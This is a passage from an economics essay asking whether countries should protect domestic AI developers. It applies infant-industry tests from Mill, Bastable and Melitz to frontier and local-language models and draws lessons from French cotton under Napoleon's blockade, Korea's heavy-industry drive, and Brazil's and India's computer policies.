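where *s* is the provider's share of the saving. If *h* is 100, *c* is 10 and the two sides split the saving equally, the price is 55. If the buyer's staff then lose their skills, so that returning to human work would cost 120, the provider can charge 65 when the contract comes up for renewal, even though its own costs have not changed.

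The buyer's government can recover part of the provider's profit by taxing the fee. In the model, a 10 percent tax would raise the buyer's total cost only from 55 to 55.5. The government would collect about 5, and the provider's income would fall to about 50.5. The provider bears most of the tax because the cost of human work limits what it can charge. But if competition had pushed the price down to 10, the buyer would bear the whole tax. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a global tax regime that would help countries tax digital transactions within their borders.

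Fees also matter when companies that sell only at home use foreign AI. The country must earn foreign currency to pay them, but a local accountant does not earn any. With balanced trade and no taxes, Levy Yeyati's model gives national income as

*E* = (1 − μ<sub>T</sub>)*Y*<sub>T</sub> / (γ<sub>T</sub> + γ<sub>N</sub>μ<sub>N</sub>).

Here *Y*<sub>T</sub> is the output of industries that trade internationally. The γs are the shares of national spending that go to traded goods (T) and to local services that can use AI (N), and the μs are the shares of revenue each sector pays to foreign AI providers. Suppose traded output is 30, people spend 30 percent of their income on traded goods and 40 percent on these local services, and nobody uses foreign AI. Income is then 100. If local services start paying 10 percent of their revenue to foreign providers, income falls to 88 if traded output stays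 at 30. Traded output would have to grow by 13 percent to keep income at 100. Consumption can still rise even if income falls, because AI makes local services cheaper.

In the model, this loss occurs when wages are already as low as workers will accept, so some displaced workers stop working instead of finding other jobs. Using Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates that further use of foreign AI in local services would then reduce the country's real output, net of imported AI, if providers took more than about 15 percent of the cost saving. The threshold for exporters is about 66 percent, because lower costs let them sell more abroad. These thresholds are model results rather than observed outcomes in Brazil, and Levy Yeyati has no data on the share that providers take.

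Exporters that rely on foreign-owned AI also have less control over what they sell. Anthropic could raise its prices or approach TCS's clients directly, and the US government could stop the service, as it did with two Anthropic models in the month the partnership began. Diligenta, TCS's British pensions and life insurance business, plans to use Claude to help serve more than 22 million policyholders. If Diligenta lost access, TCS would have to switch models or find enough trained staff to do the work.

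## When is it worth protecting a young industry?

TCS would be less exposed if an Indian company made a model as good as Claude. But a new Indian developer would start with far less experience than Anthropic, and for some years it would probably charge more or offer less. Economists use the term "infant industry" for an industry that cannot yet match foreign rivals but might if it had time to learn. A government can give it that time with a subsidy (public money for producers), a tariff (a tax on imports) or a quota (a limit on the quantity of imports). Taxpayers or customers bear the cost, so the case for protection depends on whether the industry's later benefits to them will make up for it.

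### An old argument for temporary protection

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, put this case to Congress in the *Report on Manufactures* (1791). European factories had already perfected their methods, and American investors were wary of untried businesses. Hamilton thought the greatest obstacle was foreign governments' subsidies to their own exporters. He proposed tariffs and subsidies, which he called "bounties", and considered subsidies in some respects the best method because they encouraged new businesses most directly. Congress did not support the subsidies but adopted nearly all the proposed tariffs in early 1792, according to *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"*. The tariffs were moderate because Hamilton planned to pay the public debt with taxes on imports and did not want to discourage imports.

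The German economist Friedrich List developed the argument for protecting young industries in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). He wrote that a nation must give up some wealth now to gain skill and productive power later, in a passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power*. Shafaeddin's *What Did Frederick List Actually Say?* finds that List wanted to protect selected industries and did not oppose trade, though some economists read him as a defender of decades of protection for all manufacturing.

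The English philosopher John Stuart Mill was a free trader, but he accepted a narrow version of the argument. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he reasoned that a tariff normally makes a country use more labour than it needs to obtain the same goods. But one country may lead in an industry only because it started sooner, and a latecomer might do as well or better once its workers had learned the trade. A temporary tariff could then be justified if there were good grounds to expect the industry to manage without it eventually. Mill wanted the tariff to shrink in its later years and compared it to a patent, which also gives a producer a temporary advantage at customers' expense.

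### Two tests and a worked example

Mill's test is that the industry must eventually survive unaided. The economist Charles Francis Bastable added in 1887 that survival is not enough, because the later gains must also exceed the cost of getting there. Let *C*<sub>t</sub> be the cost of support in year *t*, *B*<sub>t</sub> the benefit in that year and *r* the discount rate, which reduces the value of money that arrives later. Bastable's test is

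Σ *B*<sub>t</sub> / (1 + *r*)<sup>t</sup> > Σ *C*<sub>t</sub> / (1 + *r*)<sup>t</sup>,

where Σ means adding up all the years.

Suppose a government spends 1 billion a year for five years to establish an industry, which then saves the country 0.8 billion a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a billion due in a year is worth 952 million today, because 952 million would grow to a billion in that year at 5 percent interest. The support is worth 4.33 billion today and the savings 4.84 billion, so the project is worth its cost.

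The project passes the test only narrowly, though. If the industry has less than an 89 percent chance of success, the expected savings fall below the cost, unless the government can recognise failure early and stop paying. If the technology is obsolete after three years of savings, those savings are worth only 1.71 billion and the project fails the test. To pass with only three years of savings, it would have to save just over 2 billion a year.

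### Why would investors not pay for it?

Private investors might be expected to fund a project that passes both tests. Panagariya and Rajagopalan give an example in *Episode 2*, a recorded discussion of infant industries. A country buys a million widgets now and a million later, and imports cost $90 each. A local firm would spend $100 to make each widget now, but experience would cut that to $79 later. Selling at the import price, it would lose $10 million and then earn $11 million. In 1955 the British economist James Meade pointed out that if such a firm keeps what it learns to itself, it can borrow to cover the early losses and needs no government help.

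The case for public support is stronger when others can copy what the firm learns. Rivals can then make widgets for $79 without bearing the early losses, and competition pushes the price down to that level. The pioneer never recovers its $10 million, so nobody wants to go first. Sidgwick argued more generally in *The Principles of Political Economy* that an initial outlay may be worthwhile for the community without ever being profitable for the capitalist who made it.

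AI investors have accepted years of losses, so if they won't fund a domestic developer, the government should find out why. Investors may expect its engineers to leave and take their knowledge to other local firms, which would hurt the investors but benefit the country. Local investors may be too small to finance the project. Or investors may have studied the plan and concluded it would fail, in which case public money would probably be lost too.

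### Protection without learning

In 1969 the American economist Robert Baldwin objected that a tariff might not produce any learning. Panagariya and Rajagopalan adapt the widget example to explain this. Suppose $5 of the initial $100 cost pays for research that will make later production cheaper. A $10 tariff raises the price of imports to $100, so a firm that does the research breaks even, and its rivals then copy the results. A firm that skips the research makes widgets for $95, sells them for $100, earns $5 million and closes when the tariff ends. Customers have paid an extra $10 million, half for the firm's profit and half for the higher cost of making widgets at home, and the country still can't compete.

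A research subsidy or a patent would reward the learning itself. If the learning consists of workers' skills, the firm might not need help, because workers could accept lower wages now in return for higher pay later, though many could not afford to. Baldwin's objection is also weaker when firms learn automatically by producing.

The same problem could arise if a government required its ministries to buy AI from a local company. The company might put its own name on a foreign open-weight model and collect the money without training any staff. It would find it harder to collect a grant for documented experiments and staff training without learning something.

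Protected firms also have reason to ask for more time. As Econlib notes, an infant industry often "doesn't grow up but stays protected". Panagariya and Rajagopalan cite 1960s Singapore as a rare exception, because officials reviewed firms every six months and threatened to end protection if the firms had not learned.

### Choosing between a subsidy, a tariff and a quota

*When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) compares the three instruments in a mathematical model where firms learn by producing and each firm's experience lowers costs for every other firm in the country. Firms ignore this benefit to others, so together they produce too little.

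If the government can adjust its policy freely, a subsidy works best. Interest aside, the subsidy should equal the difference between the industry's current cost and its eventual cost. If a product costs 100 now and will cost 60 when the industry matures, the subsidy starts at 40 and falls to zero. Customers pay 60 throughout, and the government doesn't tax imports.

The extra cost of the learning period adds up to a fixed sum, *F*. Let *W*<sub>1</sub> be the country's yearly benefit with a mature home industry, *W*<sub>0</sub> its yearly benefit from imports alone, and *T* the number of years the government plans for. Support is worthwhile if

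*T*(*W*<sub>1</sub> − *W*<sub>0</sub>) > *F*.

The result depends heavily on how different the home product is from the import. If the two are nearly identical and will eventually cost the same, customers gain almost nothing from having both, and the industry can't repay *F*. A home industry whose product will become much cheaper than the import may still be worth supporting.

A government that can't afford subsidies can use a tariff, but customers then pay more for imports while the home industry learns. The tariff is useless if the home product starts out so expensive that nobody would buy it even without imports.

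Melitz finds that a quota is better than a tariff when the policy is difficult to change. Suppose people want 800 imported units a year now but will want only 500 once the home industry is mature. A quota of 500 raises the price of imports at first. As the home product becomes cheaper, customers switch to it by choice, and the quota gradually stops affecting the price. A fixed 20 percent tariff would still raise prices years after the industry had finished learning. A quota can sometimes beat a subsidy too, because it doesn't require the government to know how fast firms are learning.

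Quotas and tariffs on foreign AI would also hurt the many other businesses that use it as an input. The Portuguese firm that writes accounting software with a foreign model would have to pay more or use a worse one. In Indonesia, tariffs on inputs lowered the productivity of the manufacturers that imported those inputs. A subsidy for a domestic developer at least leaves other firms free to buy the best model.

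### Does a frontier model pass?

In Melitz's model, the foreign industry has finished learning and its costs no longer change, but frontier AI companies are still improving quickly and spending more each year. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Their figure comes from a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, which predates the models of 2025 and 2026. More recent figures from Epoch AI show no sign of a slowdown. They imply that Anthropic's spending on computing grew more than fourfold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, so spending on training may have grown more slowly.

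If support in the worked example had to double every year to keep up with the leaders, five years would cost 25.3 billion in today's money instead of 4.33 billion. The industry would then have to save 4.2 billion a year for ten years.

Savings would probably shrink too, because a home-built model saves a country at most what an equally capable foreign one would have cost, and that price keeps falling. In the table, assumed savings start at 0.8 billion in the sixth year and then fall in line with different estimates of AI prices.

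| Yearly fall in price for equal capability | Source of the rate | Value today of ten years' savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Original example | 4.84 billion |
| 40% | Zhu | 1.39 billion |
| 71% | Zhang and colleagues | 0.82 billion |
| 92% | Roodman and Bye | 0.65 billion |

The project fails at all three estimated rates. These calculations assume constant use, and savings could grow if people used the model much more each year. But customers soon move to newer models, and a version typically stays in service for only sixteen months. Savings over that time, at the original rate, would be worth only 0.79 billion today.

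Supporters of a national model can fairly reply that the government is paying for a team whose skills will outlast its first model. The team passes Mill's test only if it can eventually pay for new models from its own revenue or from investors who expect a profit. This is difficult in a small market. If a country accounts for 2 percent of world demand, a rival that serves half of world demand can spread the cost of training over 25 times as much demand. A developer that tried to match the leaders would therefore have to export.

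A developer that stays a few months behind can spend much less by copying methods that others have tested, but it then competes with free open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a leaked 2023 Google memo arguing that AI companies had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop rivals from overtaking them. If so, rivals can catch up with a newcomer as easily as it caught up with the leaders, and it may never earn the profits meant to repay its early losses.

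For most countries, then, training a frontier model does not make economic sense. Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude that only a few states can keep pace with the leaders, but that many more could control how they run and deploy models. A country with a large market and a developer that already sells abroad would have a better case for training its own frontier model.

### Smaller targets

A model for a local language has a better chance because it can differ more from what foreign companies sell. Suppose Senegal wanted software to transcribe court hearings in Wolof. A general model that handles Wolof badly is a poor substitute, although its next release could be better. The recordings and corrected transcripts should stay useful for longer than any one model, since developers can use them to train the next. If the programme cost 20 million a year for five years, it would need to bring benefits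 of 14 million a year to break even if the data stayed useful for ten years, or 41 million a year if the data stayed useful for only three.

Private firms may underinvest in such data because competitors could copy it, so a public grant makes sense. Publishing the data would also help foreign companies improve their models' Wolof. That would be good for Wolof speakers but make it harder for a Senegalese developer to survive without aid.

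Like food inspection, AI evaluation is a public service that may never pay for itself through sales. Mill's test is therefore the wrong one to apply, but Bastable's comparison of costs and benefits still works. British and American officials tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and published their results a week after its release, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The model never achieved the most serious kind of attack on 41 tasks based on recent software flaws, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of twenty. These results will soon be out of date, but the testers can use their experience on the next model.

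Chip components are a more typical infant industry. A company that makes pumps for chip factories, for example, might need years of production to make them reliable enough. If the country has no chip factories, a tariff on foreign pumps would not bring the company any customers. The company would have to export, so help with research and testing would be more useful than a tariff. The case for support is strongest where local firms already make similar equipment and customers will keep buying the component for many years, though a change in chip design could still make it obsolete.

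Engineers who run data centres learn skills they can use with several generations of chips. But their experience does little to reduce the price of chips or electricity. If those make up 80 percent of a data centre's costs and experience cuts the rest by 30 percent, the total falls by only 6 percent. A country whose electricity costs much more than its neighbours' would probably need to subsidise its data centres indefinitely. Training grants for engineers could pass Bastable's test even in such a country, since engineers can also work for banks, hospitals and telecoms companies.

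### What does security add?

Mill accepted that a country might pay more for defence. England's Navigation Laws favoured English ships over cheaper Dutch ones, which helped provide experienced sailors for the navy. Once English ships could compete on price, Mill thought the laws were no longer justified. He rejected the same argument for growing all of Britain's food at home, because a country that buys from many places is unlikely to lose all its suppliers at once.

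Security can be added to Bastable's sum. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L*<sub>0</sub> the loss it would cause without the home industry and *L*<sub>1</sub> the loss with it, the yearly security benefit is

*S* = *p*(*L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub>).

In the example where the technology becomes obsolete after three years, the project falls 2.62 billion short. Suppose a cut-off would cost the country 10 billion, and that having the home model, even an outdated one, would reduce that loss to 4 billion throughout the ten years. If the chance of a cut-off is 2 percent a year, the added security is worth 0.12 billion a year, or a total of 0.73 billion in today's money, and the project still fails. It passes if the annual chance is above about 7 percent.

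But the country might limit the loss to 5 billion with a downloaded open-weight model. The home model would then save only 1 billion more, and would be justified only if the chance of a cut-off were above 43 percent a year. A developer seeking a subsidy can therefore make its project look far more valuable by comparing it with having no AI at all. It may also leave out its own dependence on foreign chips. Nobody can measure *p* well. The American government's block on Anthropic's models in June 2026 proves that the risk is real, but a single event can't establish whether *p* is 2 percent a year or 10.

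The size of the loss is also uncertain and may change. Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to become important for defending power grids, hospitals and other essential services against hackers. For now they call the danger "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software. A government that wants better protection from hackers this year would probably gain more by fixing those failings than by spending the same money on a national model.

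## What happened to industries that were protected?

Whether a protected industry passes Mill's and Bastable's tests depends on how fast it learns and how much its customers lose in the meantime. Past cases provide some figures, but they are hard to interpret because governments choose which industries to protect, so an industry's success or failure may reflect that choice rather than the effect of protection. The economist Réka Juhász notes that government support for chosen industries coincided with spectacular growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018).

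### French cotton spinning behind Napoleon's blockade

In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) looked for a case in which no government had chosen the industry to protect. She studied cotton spinning in the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–1815, when a blockade shut out British goods for military reasons.

In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year. British inventors then mechanised spinning with machines such as the spinning jenny, which spins several threads at once. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 jennies and France had 900. According to Juhász (2015), an earlier version of the study, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London when the blockade began. The French had learned how the machines worked by sending spies and hiring British engineers. But Britain banned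 its skilled workers from emigrating, and few people in France had run a mill.

Napoleon's navy was too weak to blockade British ports, so in 1806 he closed the Continent's ports to British goods. Smugglers got around this by shipping goods to Gibraltar, Malta, Gothenburg or the North Sea island of Heligoland, and from there into France over its land borders. After Spain revolted against French rule in 1808, the southern border was especially easy to cross. British exports to northern Europe fell to a third of their peak, while those to the Mediterranean quadrupled. The blockade therefore acted like a steep tariff in northern France and a much lower one in the south.

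To measure this, Juhász reconstructed trade routes from Lloyd's List, a London shipping newspaper. Juhász counted each kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land, because sea transport was much cheaper. By this measure, the average distance from a French department (an administrative district) to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Between 1803 and 1812, spinning capacity grew more in departments where this distance had increased more. The predicted difference in growth between a department at the 75th percentile of the increase and one at the 25th was about as large as the average department's capacity at the end of the blockade.

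Juhász (2014), an even earlier version, found no similar effect in wool spinning or leather tanning, which faced less British competition. This makes it less likely that the north grew faster for some other reason, such as better conditions for industry in general. The blockade affected raw cotton supplies about equally across France, so northern spinners gained protection without losing access to their main input.

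The effect lasted for decades. For every extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had about 3 more in 1840 and 5 or 6 more in 1887. Spinning machines wore out in roughly ten years, so the original equipment cannot explain the later differences. Departments with more spindles after the war also had more productive spinning firms 30 years later. Their industrial output per person was higher into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that.

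France kept protecting its textile industry after the Napoleonic blockade ended. It banned British textiles until 1860 and then charged tariffs of 20 to 30 percent, according to the economic history blogger pseudoerasmus in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*. In the late 1850s, a French spinner produced about 40 percent as much as a British one. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more than British, even though French wages were over a third lower. After half a century of protection, the industry still did not meet Mill's requirement that it survive unaided, and pseudoerasmus suspects that the long ban helped keep it backward.

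A comparison of French regions shows that temporary protection helped the north to adopt the new machines and keep its lead within France. It cannot show whether northern mills could have survived free trade, because the later ban protected every region. Juhász adds that French cotton exports rose after the war, and that by 1850 the largest spinning industries on the Continent were in France and in Belgium, which had been part of the Empire. In a reply quoted by pseudoerasmus, Juhász accepts that France could not compete with Britain in cloth but doubts that it would have moved into factory production so early without protection. The yarn prices fit this view, since the gap with Britain shrank from at least 100 percent to about 25 percent.

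Juhász has warned against using the study to argue for protection today. Multinational companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without closing its market. Juhász also thinks the argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier. Britain and France were far more alike before mechanisation than rich and poor countries are now, which may have helped France learn.

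### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

In January 1973 the South Korean government began promoting steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, mainly for military reasons. North Korea was arming, President Nixon had announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. Foreign lenders were sceptical. In 1969 the World Bank had blocked a Korean steel mill because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that Korea would do better to import steel and make other things.

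The government's main tool was cheap credit. Half of all domestic lending was subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates about five percentage points below ordinary ones. The chosen industries also paid less tax and could import many of their materials and machines duty-free. Tariffs on competing imports mattered less, and were lower on average for the chosen industries than for others. Korea's policy was therefore closer to the subsidies that are preferable in Melitz's model than to closing the market.

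Most of this support ended after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee in 1979. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing between 1967 and 1986. Output in the two groups followed similar paths until 1973, then diverged.

| Outcome | Average effect on targeted industries after 1972, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
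| Employment | +64% |
| Output per worker | +17% |
| Prices | −10% |
| Chance of a comparative advantage in exports | +11 percentage points |

The first row means that if two industries each produced 100 units in 1972 and the untargeted one grew to 200, the targeted one would have grown to 456. The employment effect is less certain and falls to 32 percent in data that group industries more broadly. In the last row, a product has a comparative advantage if its share of Korea's exports is larger than its share of world exports.

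The targeted industries kept their lead after support ended. Exports took longest to respond and improved most in the 1980s, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the benefit. Lane also compared Korea with other countries, in case heavy industry was growing everywhere, and found that Korea's targeted exports still stood out.

Firms seem to have learned by producing. Costs fell as an industry gained experience, and they fell more in the targeted industries. Plants also had lower costs when their industry had more experience, even after accounting for each plant's own experience. This suggests that firms learned from one another, which would strengthen the case for public support. But these results are correlations, and the plant data begin only after the drive had ended.

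Industries that bought from the targeted ones benefited too. An untargeted industry whose inputs from targeted industries were one percentage point higher as a share of its output grew by about 4.4 percent more after the drive began. Exports from these buying industries also tended to improve, mostly in the 1980s. Their prices fell, though they may already have been falling before 1973. Lane found no clear gain for the targeted industries' suppliers, perhaps because the drive favoured industries near the start of the supply chain, such as steel.

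The government also set a target for heavy and chemical products to make up half of exports by 1980, and they passed half of manufacturing exports by 1983. Export targets make it harder for a firm to collect support without learning, because foreign customers can buy elsewhere if its products are poor. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) adds that the government supported several large companies in the same market, so they still had to compete with one another. However, Lane measures the combined effect of all these policies, so the study does not show how much the export target contributed.

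Lane does not calculate what the drive cost either, so these results cannot show whether it passed Bastable's test. Investment in other industries did not fall, but it might have grown faster if they had received the same cheap loans. Some earlier researchers were more critical, and one argued in 1990 that the drive may have hurt Korea's exports compared with those of similar economies. Korea's government was also unusual in that it feared an invasion and ruled by decree, which probably made it easier to ignore companies that lobbied for support.

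### Brazil's closed computer market

Brazil protected a faster-moving industry, computers, and closed the market almost completely. From 1977 its military government reserved minicomputers and microcomputers for Brazilian companies. IBM could still make mainframes there, but not personal computers. Brazilian firms took apart American machines, mostly from IBM and Apple, and worked out how to copy them. Microcomputer production rose from 614 in 1980 to 183,000 in 1986.

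Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the performance of a protected infant industry*, tested how good these computers were for the money. A 1993 version, Luzio and Greenstein (1993), describes the method. They collected 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian models from newspaper lists published between 1984 and 1992. A simple average would have been misleading, because newer computers had more memory and larger disks. They therefore estimated an equation of roughly this form:

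log *P* = *a*<sub>t</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> log(memory) + *b*<sub>2</sub> log(disk) + …

Here *P* is the price of a computer, and each *b* shows how strongly a feature affected it. Doubling the memory, for example, raised the price by about 28 percent. The term *a*<sub>t</sub> falls over time if a computer with the same features becomes cheaper.

The price of Brazilian computers fell by about 4.6 percent a quarter between 1984 and 1990, or 17 percent a year. Brazilian firms were clearly learning, but they had started far behind. In 1984 a Brazilian computer cost almost twice as much as an equivalent American one. By 1988 the gap appears to have narrowed to 27 percent, though currency controls distorted the dollar prices. Brazilian computers were three to five years behind American ones. A buyer in Brazil in 1985, for example, got about as much for the money as an American buyer had in mid-1981.

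Protection was expensive for users. Luzio and Greenstein estimated in 1993 that users' losses equaled a third of spending on legally sold computers, but they lowered the estimate to almost 20 percent in the published version. Neither figure includes the damage to other industries. Carmakers and other exporters, for example, needed computer-controlled machine tools to keep up with foreign rivals.

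The computer makers suffered from protection too. The government required them to buy Brazilian components, which cost two to five times as much as foreign ones. The firms sold almost nothing abroad, and the home market was small for the number of firms. In 1989 Brazil produced about 92,000 microcomputers legally. If the ten largest companies made 80 percent of them, each made about 7,400 on average, so they had few sales over which to spread the cost of designing a new model.

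Many Brazilians bought smuggled computers. By one estimate, these made up 65 percent of the market by 1991. Large companies and government offices could not do this as easily, because inspectors could raid them, so they became the main customers for Brazilian computers and bore much of the cost.

Fernando Collor promised to end the policy while campaigning for president, and began dismantling it after taking office in 1990. Many customers stopped buying Brazilian computers while they waited for imports. Dollar prices then fell by 15 percent a quarter, or about 9 percent in Brazilian currency after inflation. Some companies dropped their least efficient products, and others declined rapidly. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed often ended up selling computers for joint ventures with foreign companies.

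Some of the skills developed under protection may have survived. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits Brazil's policy with developing the country's technical ability and limiting the influence of multinationals for more than a decade. The sociologist Peter Evans, who compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), argued that protection created local firms and engineers whom multinationals later wanted as partners. But multinationals may have wanted the local firms for their customers and repair shops rather than their engineers. Without records of what the engineers did next, it is hard to say how much of Brazil's investment in them was lost.

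### How India stood up to IBM

India's government was less determined than Brazil's to exclude foreign companies, but it wanted a share of their ownership. IBM entered the country in 1952 and held 70 percent of the office-machine market by the early 1970s. According to *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987), most of the nearly 1,000 computers IBM installed there were reconditioned older machines. The government complained that IBM charged its standard worldwide prices for them and sent the profits abroad.

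India's government asked IBM in 1966 and again in 1968 to share ownership of its Indian business. IBM said it would rather leave, and the government gave way. By the 1970s, however, India could get technology from European and Japanese companies instead. A law that took effect in 1974 generally limited foreign ownership to 40 percent, with higher limits for advanced technology and exports. IBM offered to split its business in two and give up majority ownership of only one part. The government refused, and IBM left in May 1978.

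Grieco (1982), in *Between dependency and autonomy*, uses India's experience with the computer industry to test two theories. Dependency writers expected multinationals' control of technology to keep poor countries weak, while the "bargaining school" thought these countries could learn to negotiate better deals. Grieco concludes that India's experience mostly supports the bargaining school. Changes in computer technology and industry structure had helped India, but so had changes in its own institutions and politics. Grieco also notes that India was far from the weakest country a multinational might face, so a smaller state could not count on the same result.

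IBM had little to lose by leaving, since India provided only 0.07 percent of its profits. India managed without IBM partly because its engineers could keep the existing computers running. A state-owned company took over IBM's maintenance work, parts and tools, and 200 former employees set up a company that bought IBM's data centres. A foreign AI provider that left a country today would normally leave nothing comparable behind.

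Indian firms soon filled some of the gap. Production of computers and related control equipment grew from 1.19 billion rupees in 1978 to 4.27 billion in 1984, or 24 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Negandhi and Palia conclude that India became self-sufficient and narrowed the technology gap. Their production figures are weak evidence for this because they include other equipment and, unlike the Brazilian price study, do not show how much buyers got for their money. In November 1984 the government made it easier to import computers. IBM soon returned, with contracts for the railways and an oil and gas consortium.

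### Did IBM's departure create India's software industry?

India became much better known for software than for computers. *Making Electronics in India* (Mistree, 2019) reports that software exports grew by 33 percent a year from 1990. At that rate, exports grow about 17-fold in ten years. People disagree about how much of this success India owed to its earlier computer policy.

The policy may deserve some credit because IBM's departure left Indian companies to do work that IBM had done. Their engineers had to maintain unfamiliar machines and write programs for computers from several makers, which was useful experience for serving foreign clients. MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn't* also places the turn towards services after IBM's exit. It describes how India had struggled to make its own computers since the 1950s. A currency crisis in 1958 made larger memory units for an early Indian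 computer, the TIFRAC, too expensive to import, and the machine was obsolete almost as soon as engineers finished it.

The timing fits this explanation only partly, because India's software skills predate IBM's departure. TCS was already selling accounting software to British building societies in 1974, according to *The Country That Exported Code But Imported Computers*, by the blogger amrithk. It sold the software through a partnership with Burroughs, an American computer maker, which brought in 90 percent of TCS's overseas revenue. Negandhi and Palia also report that India had many skilled software developers before IBM left, and that companies in South-East Asia were using Indian managers to set up computer systems.

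Mistree instead ties the growth of the software industry to the change in government policy in the 1980s. This is plausible, because programmers need good computers and restrictions on importing them would have held back software exports. But the restrictions may also have helped train some of the people who benefited when the government relaxed them. Low wages, English and engineering colleges also mattered, and would have attracted foreign clients under either policy. The boom came more than a decade after IBM left, so it supports keeping skilled people while opening up to foreign technology more than it supports forcing out a supplier.

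### Why did Korea do better than Brazil?

The table compares the four cases. Nobody has measured all of these features in the same way, so some entries are rough judgements.

| | French cotton | Korean heavy industry | Brazilian computers | Indian computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Yarn cost at least double the British price | Lenders doubted that Korea could compete | Three to five years behind | Far behind, with many old machines in use |
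| Technical change | Fast | Mostly slower | Very fast | Very fast |
| Pressure to export | None from the blockade | Strong, with a national target | Almost none | Weak for computers, stronger for software |
| Market | Large, including much of the Empire | Small at home, so firms needed exports | Fairly large, but many firms and much smuggling | Small |
| Effect on users | Dearer yarn, by an unknown amount | Buyers gained, but taxpayers and savers bore unknown costs | Loss of almost 20% of spending | Unknown |

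Access to inputs may explain as much of the difference between Korea and Brazil as exports do. Korean firms could import many materials and machines without duty, while Brazilian firms had to buy expensive local components. Even with excellent engineers, a Brazilian company would have struggled to sell a computer abroad if its parts cost twice as much as a rival's. France also protected its spinners' yarn during the blockade without putting some regions at a disadvantage in buying raw cotton.

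The speed of technical change mattered too. A Korean steelmaker could use a new mill for decades and improve how it ran the plant, but a Brazilian firm that had learned to make last year's computer soon had to copy the next one. France is a partial exception, because yarn-making was also changing quickly. The real price of fine British yarn had fallen tenfold in ten years. But the machines were cheap and fairly simple, and French workers could keep learning on later versions.

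Four cases are too few to establish which of these features mattered most, since Korea differed from Brazil in nearly all of them. Brazil's experience does show that learning is not enough. Its computers improved quickly throughout the 1980s, but most customers who could choose a foreign computer still did.

### Is AI more like cotton or computers?

AI resembles computers most in how quickly it changes, and it changes even faster. At Brazil's rate of price decline, a firm three years behind would charge about 75 percent more for the same computer. If AI costs fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a developer one year behind could have costs 13 times as high as the best offer on the market. It could avoid much of this gap by starting from a foreign open-weight model, but it would then depend on others for most of its progress, much as Brazil's computer makers did.

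Businesses use AI, as they use computers, to make other things, so restricting foreign models would hurt them much as Brazil's computer policy hurt its carmakers. Enforcement would also be uneven. A student could download an open-weight model more easily than a Brazilian could smuggle in a computer, while a ministry would probably have to obey the rule and use the worse product. A policy that forced a national developer to buy inferior domestic chips would repeat one of Brazil's most expensive mistakes.

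In AI, as in cotton spinning, people learn much of what they need by doing the work. French spinners had access to the designs of British machines but needed people who had built and run them. An AI developer can likewise read about how others train models and still lack engineers who know what to do when a training run goes wrong. Hiring a few such people can help a whole industry. After British engineers built a large mill in Toulouse, for example, other French firms hired some of them.

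China's AI developers, who face little American competition at home, are in some ways like the spinners of northern France. But many French firms could afford to try mechanized spinning, because a spinning jenny originally cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, while few companies can afford to train a frontier model. This expense also makes it harder to copy Korea's practice of supporting several rivals. A government with enough chips for one large training run would have to divide them among developers, which might then all be too small to compete.

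## How does a supplier's position become bargaining power?

Most countries will keep buying frontier AI from abroad. A seller that the buyer can't easily replace can charge more, and the seller's government may also be able to demand policy changes. How much either can get depends on what the buyer would do without the supply.

### When one side needs the trade more

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which trade makes a state more powerful. Through the supply effect, the state obtains goods that strengthen it, such as oil for its army. Through the influence effect, it gains power over partners that would suffer if it stopped trading with them.

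Suppose a small country trades 10 billion a year, 6 billion of it with a large neighbour whose total trade is 600 billion. That 6 billion is 60 percent of the small country's trade but only 1 percent of its neighbour's. Both countries benefit from the trade, but stopping it would hurt the neighbour far less. A dependent state that buys a frontier model is in a similar position to the small country. It gets the supply effect, perhaps as better software for defending its power grid, and the supplier's government gets the influence effect.

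The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. But American power may come mainly from services. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) estimate that it relies on finance, whereas almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. Access to an AI model is also a service, so America's weaker position in trade may be a poor guide to its power over AI users.

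### Control over a hub

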